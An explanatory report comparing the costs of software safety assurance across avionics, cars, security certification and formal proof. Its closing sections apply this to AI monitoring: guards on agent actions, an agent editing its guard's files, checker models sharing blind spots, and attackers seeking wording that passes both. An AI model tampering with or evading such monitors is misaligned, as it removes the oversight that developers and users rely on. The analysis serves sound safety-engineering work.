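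The two estimates also concern different editions of the guidance. Rockwell Collins's is for DO-178B, from 1992, and Hilderman's is for DO-178C, from 2011. Hilderman says that under DO-178B companies often met level C with sketchy low-level requirements, which left many branches untested. DO-178C made them write the requirements in full, which raised the cost of level C and narrowed the gap between C and B. This is a good reason for the cost increase from C to B to be smaller, but it hardly explains a drop from a doubling to 10 per cent.

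Everyone who gives these estimates has something to sell. AFuzion is paid to help companies comply, so it benefits if clients believe a well-trained team can reach level A. Toolmakers benefit from high estimates of what certification costs without their tools. *Coverity*, Uchenick's sales paper for a program that finds coding errors, puts certification at $25 to $100 per line, or $2.5 million to $10 million for 100,000 lines. Scrutiny of the most critical code can double that, to between $5 million and $20 million.

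At an assumed $100 an hour, level A costs about $7 million to $27 million using the Rockwell Collins range, and about $2 million to $5 million using the range with Hilderman's steps. Uchenick's figures are therefore much closer to Rockwell Collins's, which as an avionics maker had little reason to make certification look cheap either. Quéré and Baufreton rank the effort for levels A and B about equal, as Hilderman does, and the effort for C far below B, as Rockwell Collins does. All of them agree that going from D to C adds substantial cost.

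### Where the money for level A goes

Hilderman argues that people overlook the hardware cost of level A. The allowed failure rate is a hundred times lower at level A than at level B. Hilderman says better software cannot achieve that reduction, so it has to come mainly from redundant hardware, which "greatly increases total product cost". Moving from B to A can therefore add little to the cost of the software but much to the cost of the whole system. None of Hilderman's percentages includes the added hardware cost.

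This is right about parts that wear out or break at random. If one brake computer burns out, a second can take over. But if both run the same program, a software fault will cause the same mistake in both at the same moment. Giving each computer a separately written program helps only partly, since such programs tend to fail together. Redundant hardware can therefore make a system a hundred times less likely to fail from broken parts, but it gives no reason to expect the software to be a hundred times less likely to contain a fatal error.

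Companies can also spread the software cost over several customers. RTI, which sells communication software for aircraft, offers its product with the level A evidence already complete, so each buyer pays a share of the cost instead of producing thousands of documents. That share depends on how many others buy the same component.

### What engineers reported in two surveys

Estimates from consultants and vendors can be compared with the views of the engineers who do the work. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports a NASA-led survey, conducted in the winter of 1998–99, of people in the United States who developed or approved software under DO-178B. The team surveyed 416 people at more than 70 companies and received 300 replies, of which 292 were usable. It recruited through companies because there was no list of such engineers from which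 to draw a random sample. About 84 per cent of the respondents had worked on level A or B software.

The team asked people to rate costs in words, from "negligible" to "nearly prohibitive", and to say how much of each activity their company would do if nobody required it.

| Requirement | Cost "substantial" or worse | Would do as much, or almost as much, if not required |
|---|---|---|
| MC/DC (level A only) | about 75% | 24% |
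| Tracing requirements through to code and tests | 55% | 66% |
| Checking by someone other than the author | 48% | 59% |
| Qualifying the tools | 40% | at most 37% |
| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% |

Most companies would trace requirements, have a second person check the work and run quality assurance even without the standard, so it adds much less to their costs than the full cost of these activities. This supports Hilderman's low figure for level D, where most of the work is of this kind.

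By contrast, respondents with level A experience, the only ones who answered questions about MC/DC, rated it by far the most expensive of the five. About 71 per cent of them said that their company would do substantially less of it, or none, if it were not required. These answers are hard to reconcile with a 5 per cent increase in cost from level B to level A, although "substantial" cannot be converted into a percentage. Several respondents said that the cost fell once they had suitable tools, and tools have had many years to improve since then. Hilderman may therefore be right about well-equipped teams today but wrong about the teams that Rockwell Collins had in mind in 2009.

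The engineers disagreed about how much value they got for the money. About 71 per cent said they never or rarely found errors through MC/DC, but 21 of the 116 who had found any said at least some were safety-critical. Slightly under half of all those asked considered MC/DC extremely or somewhat valuable.

Experience made compliance cheaper. People from companies with many approved projects attributed less cost to quality assurance than people from companies with few, probably because the same staff and procedures served several projects. People also attributed less cost to independent checking as experience with DO-178B rose. A company's first certified project is therefore likely to cost more than later ones at the same level.

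Some of the cost did not depend on how dangerous the software was, and a better-run regulator could have avoided it without lowering any level. The FAA approves software through regional offices, and 52 of the respondents who rated these offices had dealt with more than one. Of those 52, 39 had received conflicting guidance from different offices within three years, and 61 per cent of the 39 said that this had caused major additional costs. Across the whole survey, 55 per cent had been required to update documents near the end of a project in ways that did not affect the product's safety or maintenance.

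A later European survey went to 29 organisations in an EU avionics research project, and ten answered at least part of it. On average they estimated that verification and certification, including all reviews and tests, took 40 per cent of a project's budget. They worked most often at Level C.

If checking and approval take 40 per cent of the budget, they add two-thirds to the cost of everything else. Ordinary software also needs some testing, so the extra cost of certification must be lower than that, which is consistent with Hilderman's 55 per cent at level C. But some of the extra cost falls in the other 60 per cent, because strict tests also force developers to write more detailed requirements. Ten replies are too few to settle the matter in any case.

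Rockwell Collins has itself reported a higher share. In Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?*, the company says its certification costs have exceeded its product development costs for the first time. It blames the difficulty of getting approval in several countries and the growing number of connections between cockpit systems. Neither is a rise in level, so certifying a product at a given level can become more expensive while the standard stays the same.

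### Cars

The published figures for cars rest on even less evidence. The best-known multipliers come from *ISO 26262 Compliance*, Beecher's blog post for New Eagle, which supplies electronic control units for vehicles. Beecher writes that, relative to a system that merely works, planning, carrying out, verifying and documenting compliance multiplies the effort by 1.5 to 3 at ASIL A, 2 to 4 at B, 5 to 8 at C, and 10 or more at D.

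Beecher describes these as multipliers that "could be considered" and cites no source for them. They also conflict with the claim just above them that cost and complexity may rise up to tenfold with each step. Three tenfold steps would make ASIL D a thousand times as expensive as ASIL A, whereas the multipliers make it roughly three to seven times as expensive, or somewhat more. New Eagle sells components and advice for reducing the cost of compliance, so, like the aviation toolmakers, it has an interest in a high starting figure.

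The largest jump in Beecher's list is from ASIL B to ASIL C. A plausible reason is that engineers may describe their design informally at ASIL B, while at ASIL C the standard highly recommends modelling languages with stricter rules. In Hilderman's older article, costs rise much less between levels, for cars as for aircraft. ASIL D costs 30 per cent more than ASIL B in that article, but at least two and a half times as much by Beecher's multipliers.

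Solcept estimates 125 to 500 person-hours per thousand lines of code at ASIL A and B, and 400 to 2,500 at ASIL C and D, though it puts a question mark beside C. At eight hours a day, a 100,000-line program would take about 1,600 to 6,300 person-days at A and B, and 5,000 to 31,300 at C and D. For a very rough first estimate, Solcept suggests one hour per line, or 12,500 person-days for the same program. Making an existing program safe takes almost as long as writing a new one, because the safety requirements usually force developers to restructure it.

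The hours are the Rockwell Collins estimates converted to another unit, so they do not independently support those estimates. Rockwell Collins gave 3 to 20 lines a day for levels A and B together. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 0.4 to 2.5 lines an hour, or 400 to 2,500 hours per thousand lines. Solcept applied these figures to cars by treating ASIL C and D as equivalent to DAL B and A, and ASIL A and B as equivalent to DAL D and C. No car project contributed to the figures, and engineers do not agree that the levels match this way.

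Solcept's two methods also differ widely on how much more the upper pair of levels costs than the lower pair. Its factors of 5 and 7 make the upper pair 1.4 times as expensive, while the geometric midpoints of its ranges in hours, 250 and 1,000, make it four times as expensive. The first figure rests mainly on Hilderman and the second on Rockwell Collins, so the automotive estimates repeat the disagreement found in aviation. A budget based on any of these figures is likely to be wrong by a factor of several, and a manager would do better to start from the company's own past projects.

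### Nine objectives and a factor of ten thousand

The costs are uncertain, but they all rise far more slowly than the strictness of the safety target. Between levels C and A, the allowed failure rate falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ per hour. The table compares that fall with the change in the work required.

| From level C to level A | Increase |
|---|---|
| Objectives in DO-178C (62 to 71) | 1.15 times |
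| Software cost, Hilderman | 1.16 times |
| Software cost, Rockwell Collins | 3.3 to 5 times |
| Failure-free running needed to demonstrate the allowed rate | 10,000 times |

If the cost increase is spread evenly over the four factors of ten, the Rockwell Collins figures imply that making the target ten times stricter raises the cost of software by 35 to 50 per cent. Hilderman's figures imply a rise of about 4 per cent. Under the 3/*r* rule, the amount of testing would rise by 900 per cent each time.

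Hilderman's increase in cost is nearly the same as the increase in the number of objectives, but that number understates how much more work level A requires. RTI relies on it when it infers, from only nine more objectives at A than at C, that certification at C must take only modestly less effort. Objectives differ in how much work they take. MC/DC counts as one objective, and most of the engineers in NASA's survey who had used it called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Objectives that already apply at C also become more demanding at A. Rapita Systems counts 8 objectives at level C that must be checked by someone other than the person who did the work, and 33 at level A. RTI counts 5 and 30, which is the same increase of 25.

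Level A's target failure rate is ten thousand times lower than level C's, and the estimates put its cost at no more than five times as much. That would be a remarkable bargain if somebody had shown that level A software fails ten thousand times less often, but the estimates contain no such evidence. As Rushby noted, nobody recorded why the extra objectives should make failures rarer by the required factor. If DO-178C added twenty objectives between C and A instead of nine, level A would cost more and the target would still be 10⁻⁹.

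The cost of a level is therefore the cost of following a process that experts have agreed to accept. Because that cost is not tied to a particular failure rate, nobody can extend the curve to find the cost of achieving a rate of 10⁻¹¹. Regulators accept process levels in place of testing where testing is impossible, which is a judgement about good engineering and past experience.

At level C, engineers could check that judgement before the software enters service, because twenty test rigs could complete the required 34 years of failure-free running in less than two years. They could not check it in advance at level A, where regulators depend most on the process.

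The additional work at level A also mainly targets errors in the code. Besides MC/DC, developers must show that the compiled program corresponds to the source code they reviewed. But in NASA's survey, 28 per cent of respondents had worked on a system whose software contributed to a fault serious enough to need a service bulletin or an official safety order, even though the software complied with DO-178B. Of the 146 causes they named, 69 were in the requirements, 32 in the design and 35 in the code. MC/DC can expose a missing requirement when part of the program does something that no requirement mentions. But if a requirement is wrong and the programmers implement it faithfully, the tests will pass at every level.

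## Cost models, and designs that keep the critical part small

A statistical model fitted to finished projects seems a more neutral source of costs than the practitioners' estimates, but few projects have worked at the strictest levels. Whichever figures are right, a designer can lower the cost by making less of the system critical. The savings depend on how steeply cost rises with strictness and on whether the parts of the system fail independently.

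### How a cost model prices reliability

A parametric cost model starts from the size of a program and adjusts for whatever else affects the effort, such as the skill of the team. Boehm, Abts and Chulani (2000), in *Software Development Cost Estimation Approaches*, survey the best-known models, several of which are commercial products with secret equations. COCOMO II, which Boehm's own group developed, is public. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives the equation:

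effort in person-months = 2.94 × size^*E* × *M*₁ × *M*₂ × … × *M*₁₇

Size is in thousands of lines of code. For an average large project *E* is 1.15, so doubling the size slightly more than doubles the effort. Each *M* is a multiplier for one feature of the project, equal to 1.00 when that feature is ordinary. An ordinary program of 100,000 lines takes 587 person-months, or about 20 people for 30 months.

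One of the seventeen multipliers is for required reliability. Its value depends on the effects of a failure, and it differs between building the software and maintaining it.

| Effect of a failure | Multiplier for development | Multiplier for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Slight inconvenience | 0.82 | 1.23 |
| Low, easily recoverable losses | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Moderate, easily recoverable losses | 1.00 | 1.00 |
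| High financial loss | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Risk to human life | 1.26 | 1.07 |

Software whose failure could risk human life therefore takes 26 per cent more effort to build than ordinary software, or about 150 more person-months for the 100,000-line program. It takes 54 per cent more effort to build than the least reliable kind, but that kind is harder to maintain. If an ordinary program needs as much effort in maintenance as in development, the life-critical version takes only 14 per cent more effort over its lifetime than the least reliable one.

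These increases are far smaller than Rockwell Collins's, partly because strict assurance can raise other multipliers too. The reliability multiplier adds 26 per cent to effort and documentation far beyond what maintainers need adds 23 per cent, so the two together add 55 per cent. The team's ability has an even larger effect than reliability. Analysts in the 90th percentile need 29 per cent less effort than average ones, which more than offsets the 26 per cent.

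Boehm's group fitted the model to 161 projects with a Bayesian method, which combines experts' estimates of each multiplier with the project data and gives more weight to the experts where the data are noisy. The model has more than twenty parameters, with only about seven projects for each, so the 26 per cent is partly expert opinion.

The model also has no rating above "risk to human life". A machine that could kill one operator therefore gets the same multiplier as an airliner's flight controls, and DAL A software gets the same multiplier as DAL B. Each step in the table adds 9 to 15 per cent to development, so one more step on the same trend would give a multiplier of about 1.4, but no project data support that number. Like the practitioners' figures, the multiplier is not tied to any failure rate. Because the model is fitted to ordinary projects, it can show that reliability is one moderate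 influence on cost among many, but not how much the strictest levels cost.

### Whether a mature process pays for SIL 3

In a 2000 paper, Oddur Benediktsson tried to connect the COCOMO cost model to the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508. According to Ganssle's summary in *The Cost of Quality* (2012), software at SIL 3 takes about 1.7 times the effort of an ordinary product. But a company at level 4 of the Capability Maturity Model, the forerunner of CMMI, can build SIL 3 software with no more effort than a level 1 company needs for ordinary software.

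It looks less striking beside a later paper, *Processes for Software in Safety Critical Systems* (Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick, 2001), which uses COCOMO II to calculate how much effort a mature process saves. The saving depends heavily on the program's size. The last column below multiplies the remaining effort by 1.7.

| Lines of code | Effort saved by moving from the bottom of level 1 to level 4 | SIL 3 at level 4, relative to ordinary software at level 1 |
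|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13% | 1.5 times |
| 100,000 | 25% | 1.3 times |
| 1 million | 35% | 1.1 times |
| 10 million | 44% | slightly less than 1 |

On these figures, maturity cancels the extra cost of SIL 3 only in programs of about 5 million lines or more. The maturity figures come from a study of 112 projects, the largest of which had about 1.3 million lines.

The comparison also sets a well-run company making critical software against a badly run one making ordinary software. If the same company makes both, the SIL 3 software still costs 1.7 times as much. Benediktsson and colleagues argue that SIL 3 needs a mature development process, at level 3 or higher on the similar ISO 15504 scale, and that SIL 4 needs level 4. In trials of that scale, which companies joined voluntarily, only 36 per cent of the engineering processes on highly safety-critical projects reached level 3. Most of these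 teams would first have had to pay for a better process, an expense the calculation leaves out.

According to the seminar slides *Correctness by Construction*, software for Lockheed's C130J aircraft cost half as much to develop as non-critical software, because the team put more effort into the early stages, where bugs are cheaper to fix. The slides give only the ratio, which is weak support for a general rule.

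### Splitting a level between two parts

Suppose only 10,000 of a program's 100,000 lines can endanger anyone, and the engineers can keep the rest from interfering with them. Applying the life-critical rating to those lines alone saves about a fifth of the effort, by COCOMO's multipliers. Applying level A to the critical lines and level D to the rest saves about three-quarters, by Rockwell Collins's figures.

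ISO 26262 also lets car makers divide a level between components. Engineers count QM as 0, ASIL A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. A part that can cause a hazard by itself must meet the hazard's full level. If several independent parts would all have to fail to cause the hazard, their numbers need only add up to the hazard's number. Two independent parts at ASIL A can meet ASIL B (1 + 1 = 2). The addition is a simplified way of multiplying probabilities. If two independent parts each fail once in a thousand trips, both fail on the same trip about once in a million trips.

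One part at B and one at QM would also meet ASIL B, so the engineer has to choose, usually by cost. In *Exploring the Impact of Different Cost Heuristics*, Azevedo, Parker and colleagues point out that the industry has no agreed rule for how cost rises between levels, and they consider three possibilities. In one, each step costs ten times as much as the last. The other two follow a suggestion from an online forum of safety engineers that the step from B to C is larger than the steps from A to B and C to D. The table also shows the same choice worked out for ASIL D.

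| Cost rule | Cost at QM, A, B, C, D | ASIL B as B + QM | ASIL B as A + A | ASIL D as D + QM | ASIL D as B + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold steps | 0, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 10,000 | 200 |
| First experience-based rule | 0, 10, 20, 40, 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Second experience-based rule | 0, 20, 30, 45, 55 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 60 |

If cost rises tenfold with each level, splitting saves a lot of money. Under the first experience-based rule, it makes no difference at ASIL B and saves a little at ASIL D. Under the second, it costs more at both levels, because the largest increase comes between QM and ASIL A, when a project starts following the standard, and a split design incurs that increase twice.

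All three rules set the cost of a QM part at zero. That is reasonable when the design already has two parts, such as a car with two kinds of brake. If engineers add the second part only to split the safety level, they must also count the full cost of building it.

Azevedo and colleagues tested the two experience-based rules on the braking system for one wheel of an electric car, where a motor in the wheel and an electromechanical brake can each slow the wheel. They treated a complete loss of braking as ASIL D. Their model has 24 component failure modes, each of which can be assigned any of five levels, giving about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible assignments. Under the first rule, one assignment was cheapest, at 390 units. Under the second, four tied for cheapest at 585 units, and none of them matched the first rule's assignment.

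The ASIL D columns of the table explain the difference. The model contains six pairs of failures in which one component backs up another. The first rule's design gives both members of each pair level B, while the second rule's designs give one member D and the other QM. If the first rule is true, a company that follows the second spends 300 units on these pairs instead of 240. If the second rule is true, a company that follows the first spends 360 instead of 330. Both mistakes are tolerable, but if cost really rises tenfold with each step up in level, designing by the second rule costs 60,000 units instead of 1,200.

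Azevedo and colleagues call their figures illustrative, and nobody has since replaced them with measured ones. *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes* (Parker, Godof and colleagues, 2018), a larger study of the same brakes, still used the first experience-based rule. It modelled all four wheels and found 11,573 combinations of failures that could cause one of six hazards. A component can belong to hundreds of these combinations, and lowering its level may force another component's level up, so engineers cannot realistically find the cheapest design by hand.

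### Guards, and what independence means

Components also differ in price. Azevedo and colleagues assumed that, at any given level, high-voltage parts cost five times as much as simple electronics and low-voltage parts three times as much. With these prices, an equal split between the motor and the brake was no longer the cheapest option, even under the first rule. Giving both parts B costs 160 units, while putting all the rigour into the cheaper part, with D for the low-voltage brake and QM for the high-voltage motor, costs 150.

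Engineers can apply the same idea to a component that nobody can assure well at any price by adding a guard that checks it. They assure the guard to a high level and the component to a low one. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this where producing a result is difficult but checking it is simpler. In a nuclear reactor, for example, a protection system can monitor a few measurements, such as pressure, temperature and flow, and shut the reactor down when one of them leaves its safe range, without engineers having to follow everything that happens inside the core.

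Both designs work only if their parts fail independently. If two ASIL A parts share a power supply, one fault can disable both, so the pair is no more reliable than the supply. A guard that relies on the same faulty sensor as the main system won't catch the resulting mistake. The software that Azevedo's and Parker's teams used determines which parts are independent from the engineers' model of how failures spread. If the engineers leave out a shared cause, the software will treat the parts as independent and allow the lower integrity levels.

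The assumption greatly reduces how much testing seems necessary. Suppose an AI model gives at most one seriously harmful answer per 1,000 queries, and a guard misses at most one harmful answer in 1,000. If the guard is equally good at catching every kind of harmful answer, at most one query in a million leads to harm. Testing that rate directly takes 3 million clean queries by the 3/*r* rule. Testing the parts separately seems to take only 3,000 queries for the model and 3,000 harmful answers for the guard.

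But a model that gives one harmful answer per 1,000 queries must answer 3 million queries to produce the 3,000 needed for the test, which cancels the saving. Testers can write harmful answers themselves or provoke them from a deliberately unsafe model, but these may not resemble the original model's real mistakes. If 1 per cent of the real mistakes are of a kind that the guard never recognises, harm gets through about eleven times as often as calculated, and a test set without that kind will not reveal it.

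### Simple checks around a general-purpose model

An aircraft maker can assign level A to the brake software and level E to the in-flight film software because they are separate programs. In a general-purpose model, the same network produces both poems and instructions for making poison, so engineers cannot pick out a small critical part to assure strictly. Bloomfield and Rushby think that black-box tests of such models give very low confidence, and that developers therefore need guards or independently developed backups.

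Guards work best on a model's actions. If an AI agent handles a company's payments, a short conventional program can refuse any transfer above $1,000 or to an unknown account. Testers can try as many made-up forbidden transfers on it as they like, because its response does not depend on why the agent attempted a transfer. At Rockwell Collins's rates for level A, a guard of 5,000 lines would take 2 to 8 person-years. That is cheap for a frontier developer, though checking every answer adds a continuing expense. The guard is independent of the agent only if the agent cannot change it, so the agent must not be able to edit files on the machine where the guard runs.

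Guarding what a model writes is much harder. Pressure and temperature can separate a reactor's safe states from its dangerous ones, but no short list of measurements does the same for explanations of chemistry. A checker may need nearly as much skill as the author to recognise a subtle flaw in a long program. A simple guard can therefore enforce only a crude rule, such as blocking certain words, which stops many harmless answers and misses harmful ones phrased differently. Since the developer cannot foresee every use, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through representative applications, which would at least give the guards something definite to enforce.

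A second AI model could check the first, but a capable checker is no longer simple, and its developer cannot assure it much better than the model it checks. It may also have learned from much of the same data, and so share the same gaps. If the first model fails to recognise that a recipe is dangerous, a similar checker may fail too. Attackers add to the risk by looking for wording that gets past both. In the extreme case, the checker is a copy of the model and approves every mistake the model makes, so in the car makers' arithmetic the pair would rate no higher than the model alone.

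A developer can reduce the overlap by using a checker that comes from another company, was trained on different data, or sees only the proposed action and not the conversation that might have misled it. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that such diversity makes a system more reliable overall, but they say the improvement is very hard to quantify. A developer therefore has good reason to run a similar model as a checker, but in a safety case it should not multiply the two failure rates unless it has measured how often the checker misses the model's mistakes.

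## Projects with recorded costs, and what the money bought

A few projects recorded what their assurance cost and which flaws it found. Most of these projects are in computer security, where a flaw exposes secrets or lets in an attacker rather than bringing down an aircraft. The engineers used much the same checks as in avionics (reviews, tests and extensive documentation), and added mathematical proof at the strictest levels.

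### Buying a Common Criteria certificate

To get a Common Criteria certificate in the United States, a company writes down what its product's security features do and pays an independent laboratory to check the claims. A government body, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), then reviews the laboratory's work. NIAP's director gave the laboratories' figures at a conference in 2004 (Yasin, 2004, *NIAP chief touts Common Criteria*).

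| Level | Cost of evaluation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EAL2 | $100,000–170,000 | 4–6 months |
| EAL4 | $300,000–750,000 | 1–2 years |

Going up two levels therefore cost three to four times as much and took three to four times as long. But the top of the EAL4 range looks unusually high. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), charts a sample of prices for EAL2 to EAL4 on a scale that stops at $350,000. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) cites studies that put a typical evaluation at $250,000 and two years.

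The laboratory's fee doesn't include the cost of the company's own work. Laboratory officials told GAO that companies took about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could begin. Companies that kept their documents up to date paid less for later evaluations, just as avionics firms with many approved projects found compliance cheaper.

Every product evaluated by 2004 had passed. NIAP's director said that the process had removed exploitable flaws from 30 per cent of the products, and that about 40 per cent had gained new or better security features. If the 30 per cent figure also applied to products evaluated at EAL2, companies paid about $330,000 to $570,000 for each product that had an exploitable flaw removed. NIAP officials later told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly all products, with an average of two or three fixes per product. Many of these flaws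 must have been minor. One laboratory had found faults in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated.

Shostack, a security specialist, objects in *Common Criteria* that $100,000 would pay for three to six months of an expert's time to review the product itself, but he gives no figures for what the expert would find. GAO describes laboratories testing each product against its maker's claims, so a critic quoted in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) goes too far in saying that evaluators test only the paperwork. But the maker chooses the claims, and if the laboratory finds a flaw in one feature, the maker can withdraw that feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it, and the product can still get its certificate.

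GAO found that NIAP had no measure of whether evaluation made products more secure. The laboratories had records of the flaws and fixes, but NIAP had never collected the numbers because the laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with the companies. Six of the seven companies GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software, but 10 of the 18 government agencies that had bought evaluated products complained that the approved versions were out of date. An old version may lack recent security fixes, so a slow evaluation can make the buyer less safe.

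### The Standard Mail Guard

Timesheets from the LOCK project give a much more detailed record of what strict assurance costs. In 1987 the US government hired Honeywell to build LOCK, an operating system that could hold secret and unclassified files on one machine without leaking the secrets. Federal rules made the staff log their hours against more than 300 tasks, and government auditors reviewed the timekeeping. Honeywell's team later became a separate company, Secure Computing, and Smith (2001), who worked there, added up the hours in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*. By 1992 the work had cost about $23 million.

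The team aimed for A1, the top grade on the scale that the US government used before the Common Criteria. A1 requires mathematical descriptions of the security rules and the design, a proof that the design obeys the rules, and evidence that the code matches the design. Programmers spent 64,448 hours designing, writing and testing 115,887 lines of security-critical code. The formal assurance tasks added 37,581 hours, or 58 per cent.

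Smith thinks 58 per cent is too high, because the baseline leaves out the critical software's share of system design and final testing. Strict assurance, including special checks on an encryption unit, added 26 per cent to all the engineering work on LOCK.

The timesheets also cover ordinary code on the same project, a version of Unix that ran users' programs and sat outside the security-critical part. Programmers produced the core of that Unix at about 4 lines an hour and the critical code at 1.8, or 1.1 counting the formal assurance hours. With those hours included, a critical line took about 3.6 times as long as a line of the Unix core. The true ratio is probably lower, because the Unix programmers adapted existing code. The 3.6 figure falls between the estimates for level A relative to level D, 1.6 times from Hilderman and 5 to 8 times from Rockwell Collins.

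Smith recorded which activities uncovered the flaws in LOCK's central mechanism, the one that keeps secret data away from people without clearance.

| Activity | Share of assurance hours | Share of these flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the system's requirements | 19% | 21% |
| Writing the formal rules and design | 27% | 25% |
| Proving that the design obeys the rules | 8% | 25% |
| Comparing the formal design with the code | 12% | 18% |
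| Integration and system testing | 34% | 11% |

The three formal activities found 68 per cent of the flaws in 47 per cent of the hours. Of the three, proof found the most flaws per hour, with a quarter of the flaws in 8 per cent of the hours, but it can't begin until someone has written the design out formally. Writing and proving together found half the flaws in about 35 per cent of the hours.

Testing did badly partly because LOCK's managers gave it low priority. Secure Computing later spent about $9 million turning LOCK into a product, the Standard Mail Guard, which passes e-mail between secret and unclassified networks. When its testers systematically tried every kind of access between security levels, they found many more flaws in the same mechanism the formal team had studied closely.

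The company's engineers found 1,531 flaws of all kinds before the guard's first release in 1994. In a study of flaws from the guard project, only 14 per cent were of a type that formal methods could detect. The formal team found 19 per cent of the total, so at least a quarter of the flaws it found were of other types. Formal methods were good at finding breaches of the rules the team had written down, but most of the flaws had nothing to do with those rules.

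For a time the proofs did not cover the guard's main job. LOCK's central rule was that secret data must never reach an unclassified user, but the guard had to pass messages from the secret network to the unclassified one after a person had reviewed them. Its mail software therefore had permission to bypass the rule. The proof remained valid, but it exempted any software with that permission, including the mail software, which was the program most likely to leak a secret. The team extended the formal rules to the guard's behaviour only in later releases.

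LOCK never received its A1 grade because Secure Computing, a new and struggling company, could not risk the expensive revisions that evaluators might demand. The company instead gave the evidence directly to its customers, who used it in their own approval decisions. The long schedule also hurt the project, because by 1991 networked PCs were replacing the shared office computers LOCK was designed for.

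### seL4: a proof that reaches the code

LOCK's proofs covered only the design. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed a proof about the C code of seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which runs beneath all other programs and controls which memory and devices each can use. According to *Proof Statistics*, published by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C.

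Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that the proof has two stages. An abstract specification describes what each operation of the kernel should do, and a detailed design describes how. The team proved that the design never does anything the specification forbids, and then that the C code never does anything the design forbids. They wrote about 200,000 lines of proof by hand, or 27 for every line of verified code, and a program called Isabelle checked each step. The proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages, far too many for people to check reliably.

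It follows from the proof that the verified code has no buffer overflows, memory leaks or several other common faults that attackers exploit. These conclusions depend on some assumptions:

- The compiler and linker translate the C correctly. The team later proved the translation to machine code as well.
- The hardware works as its makers describe.
- The assembly code, the start-up code and the instructions that manage the processor's caches are correct.

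The 2009 proof also covered only the kernel version for one type of ARM processor, running on a single core. It did not establish that the kernel keeps data confidential, because the specification did not define confidentiality.

Klein and his colleagues published several costs per line, which differ mainly in what they count.

| What the figure counts | Person-years | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|
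| The whole project, including research, new tools and abandoned work | 25 | about $700 |
| Designing, writing and proving the kernel, without one-off tools | not given | under $400 |
| Proving the kernel only | 12 | under $350 |
| Proving a similar kernel again, with the same team and tools (an estimate) | 8–10 | about $230 |

The under-$400 figure comes from microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 group. The group's accounts differ on what the 25 person-years cover. Klein counts them all as verification, while Trustworthy Systems includes the kernel's design, documentation and code. The lowest figure assumes the low end of its range of person-years, since ten person-years would come to about $280 a line.

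All these costs are below $1,000 a line, which the group calls an industry rule of thumb for certification at EAL6. At that rate, seL4 would have cost $8.7 million, compared with about $6.1 million for the whole project at $700 a line. EAL6 certification would also have produced weaker evidence, because engineers prove things about a model of the code and connect the model to the code by testing and inspection.

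The rule of thumb rests on weak evidence, however. According to microkerneldude, the $1,000 figure came from Green Hills, which sells a rival high-assurance kernel, and covered design, coding, evaluation and certification. The seL4 figures don't include certification. Klein admits that the comparison is not entirely fair, but argues that verification is the most expensive part of certification. Proving a small kernel correct therefore seems to cost about as much as certifying one by older methods, and possibly less.

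The verifiers also found 144 bugs in the C code, besides the 16 that tests and student projects had found before verification began in earnest. The cost of just under $350 a line works out to about $21,000 for each bug the verifiers found. A more thorough test campaign might have found many of them for less, but it could not have shown that none were left.

In the seL4 group's experience, proof effort grows roughly with the square of program size. A kernel ten times the size of seL4 would then take a hundred times the work, or about 1,200 person-years for the proof alone. Klein expects well-structured applications to scale better than kernels, whose parts depend heavily on one another.

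For large systems, he recommends keeping the critical part small. One example is a device that connects a user's terminal to either of two classified networks and must never let data pass between them. Each connection runs through a copy of Linux, which has about a million lines of code, but the separation doesn't depend on Linux being secure. Whenever the user switches networks, a manager program of about 2,000 lines destroys that copy, clears the network cards and starts a new copy of Linux. Proving the manager correct would cost about $460,000 to $700,000 at seL4's rates. Proving Linux correct would cost at least $230 million, even if the effort rose only in proportion to size.

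### When AI writes the proof

Nearly all of seL4's proof was done by hand, so automation could save a lot of money. In 2016 the group reported a saving from Cogent, a programming language that compiles into C and automatically generates a proof that the C matches the original program. People still have to prove that the program meets its specification. For two file system functions totalling 500 lines, that work took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Two short functions are a small sample, and the file system used about twice as much processor time as one written directly in C.

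AI systems can now write proofs of this kind too. The work suits them because a checker such as Isabelle rejects any proof with a faulty step, so an AI can fail many times and still produce a proof as good as a mathematician's. LOCK and seL4 were finished before AI could do this, so their records don't show how much AI has saved, but they do indicate the most it could have saved on each project.

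The proof made up a large share of seL4's cost. Pistachio, an earlier and similar kernel without any proof, cost a third to a half as much per line, so a free proof would have saved about half to two-thirds of seL4's cost. The saving would be even larger by Klein's figures, in which the proof accounts for nearly all of the cost.

LOCK would have saved much less, because proving the design and comparing it with the code took only about 8 per cent of the engineering hours. The saving would rise to about 14 per cent if an AI also wrote the lemmas, which are intermediate results that served only to guide the checker and made up 61 per cent of the formal text. But if proofs had taken less work, the LOCK team could have verified more. It compared only part of the code with the design, and it gave up on formal specifications of the code because they were too complex for the tools of the late 1980s.

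Cheap proofs could be especially valuable after release, when every change to the code may invalidate part of the old proof. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) cites a study that attributed 242 recalls of American medical devices between 1992 and 1998 to faulty software. In 192 of them, programmers had introduced the defect while maintaining the software. An AI that repaired the proof after each change could catch such a defect before the changed software reached patients, if the defect violated the specification.

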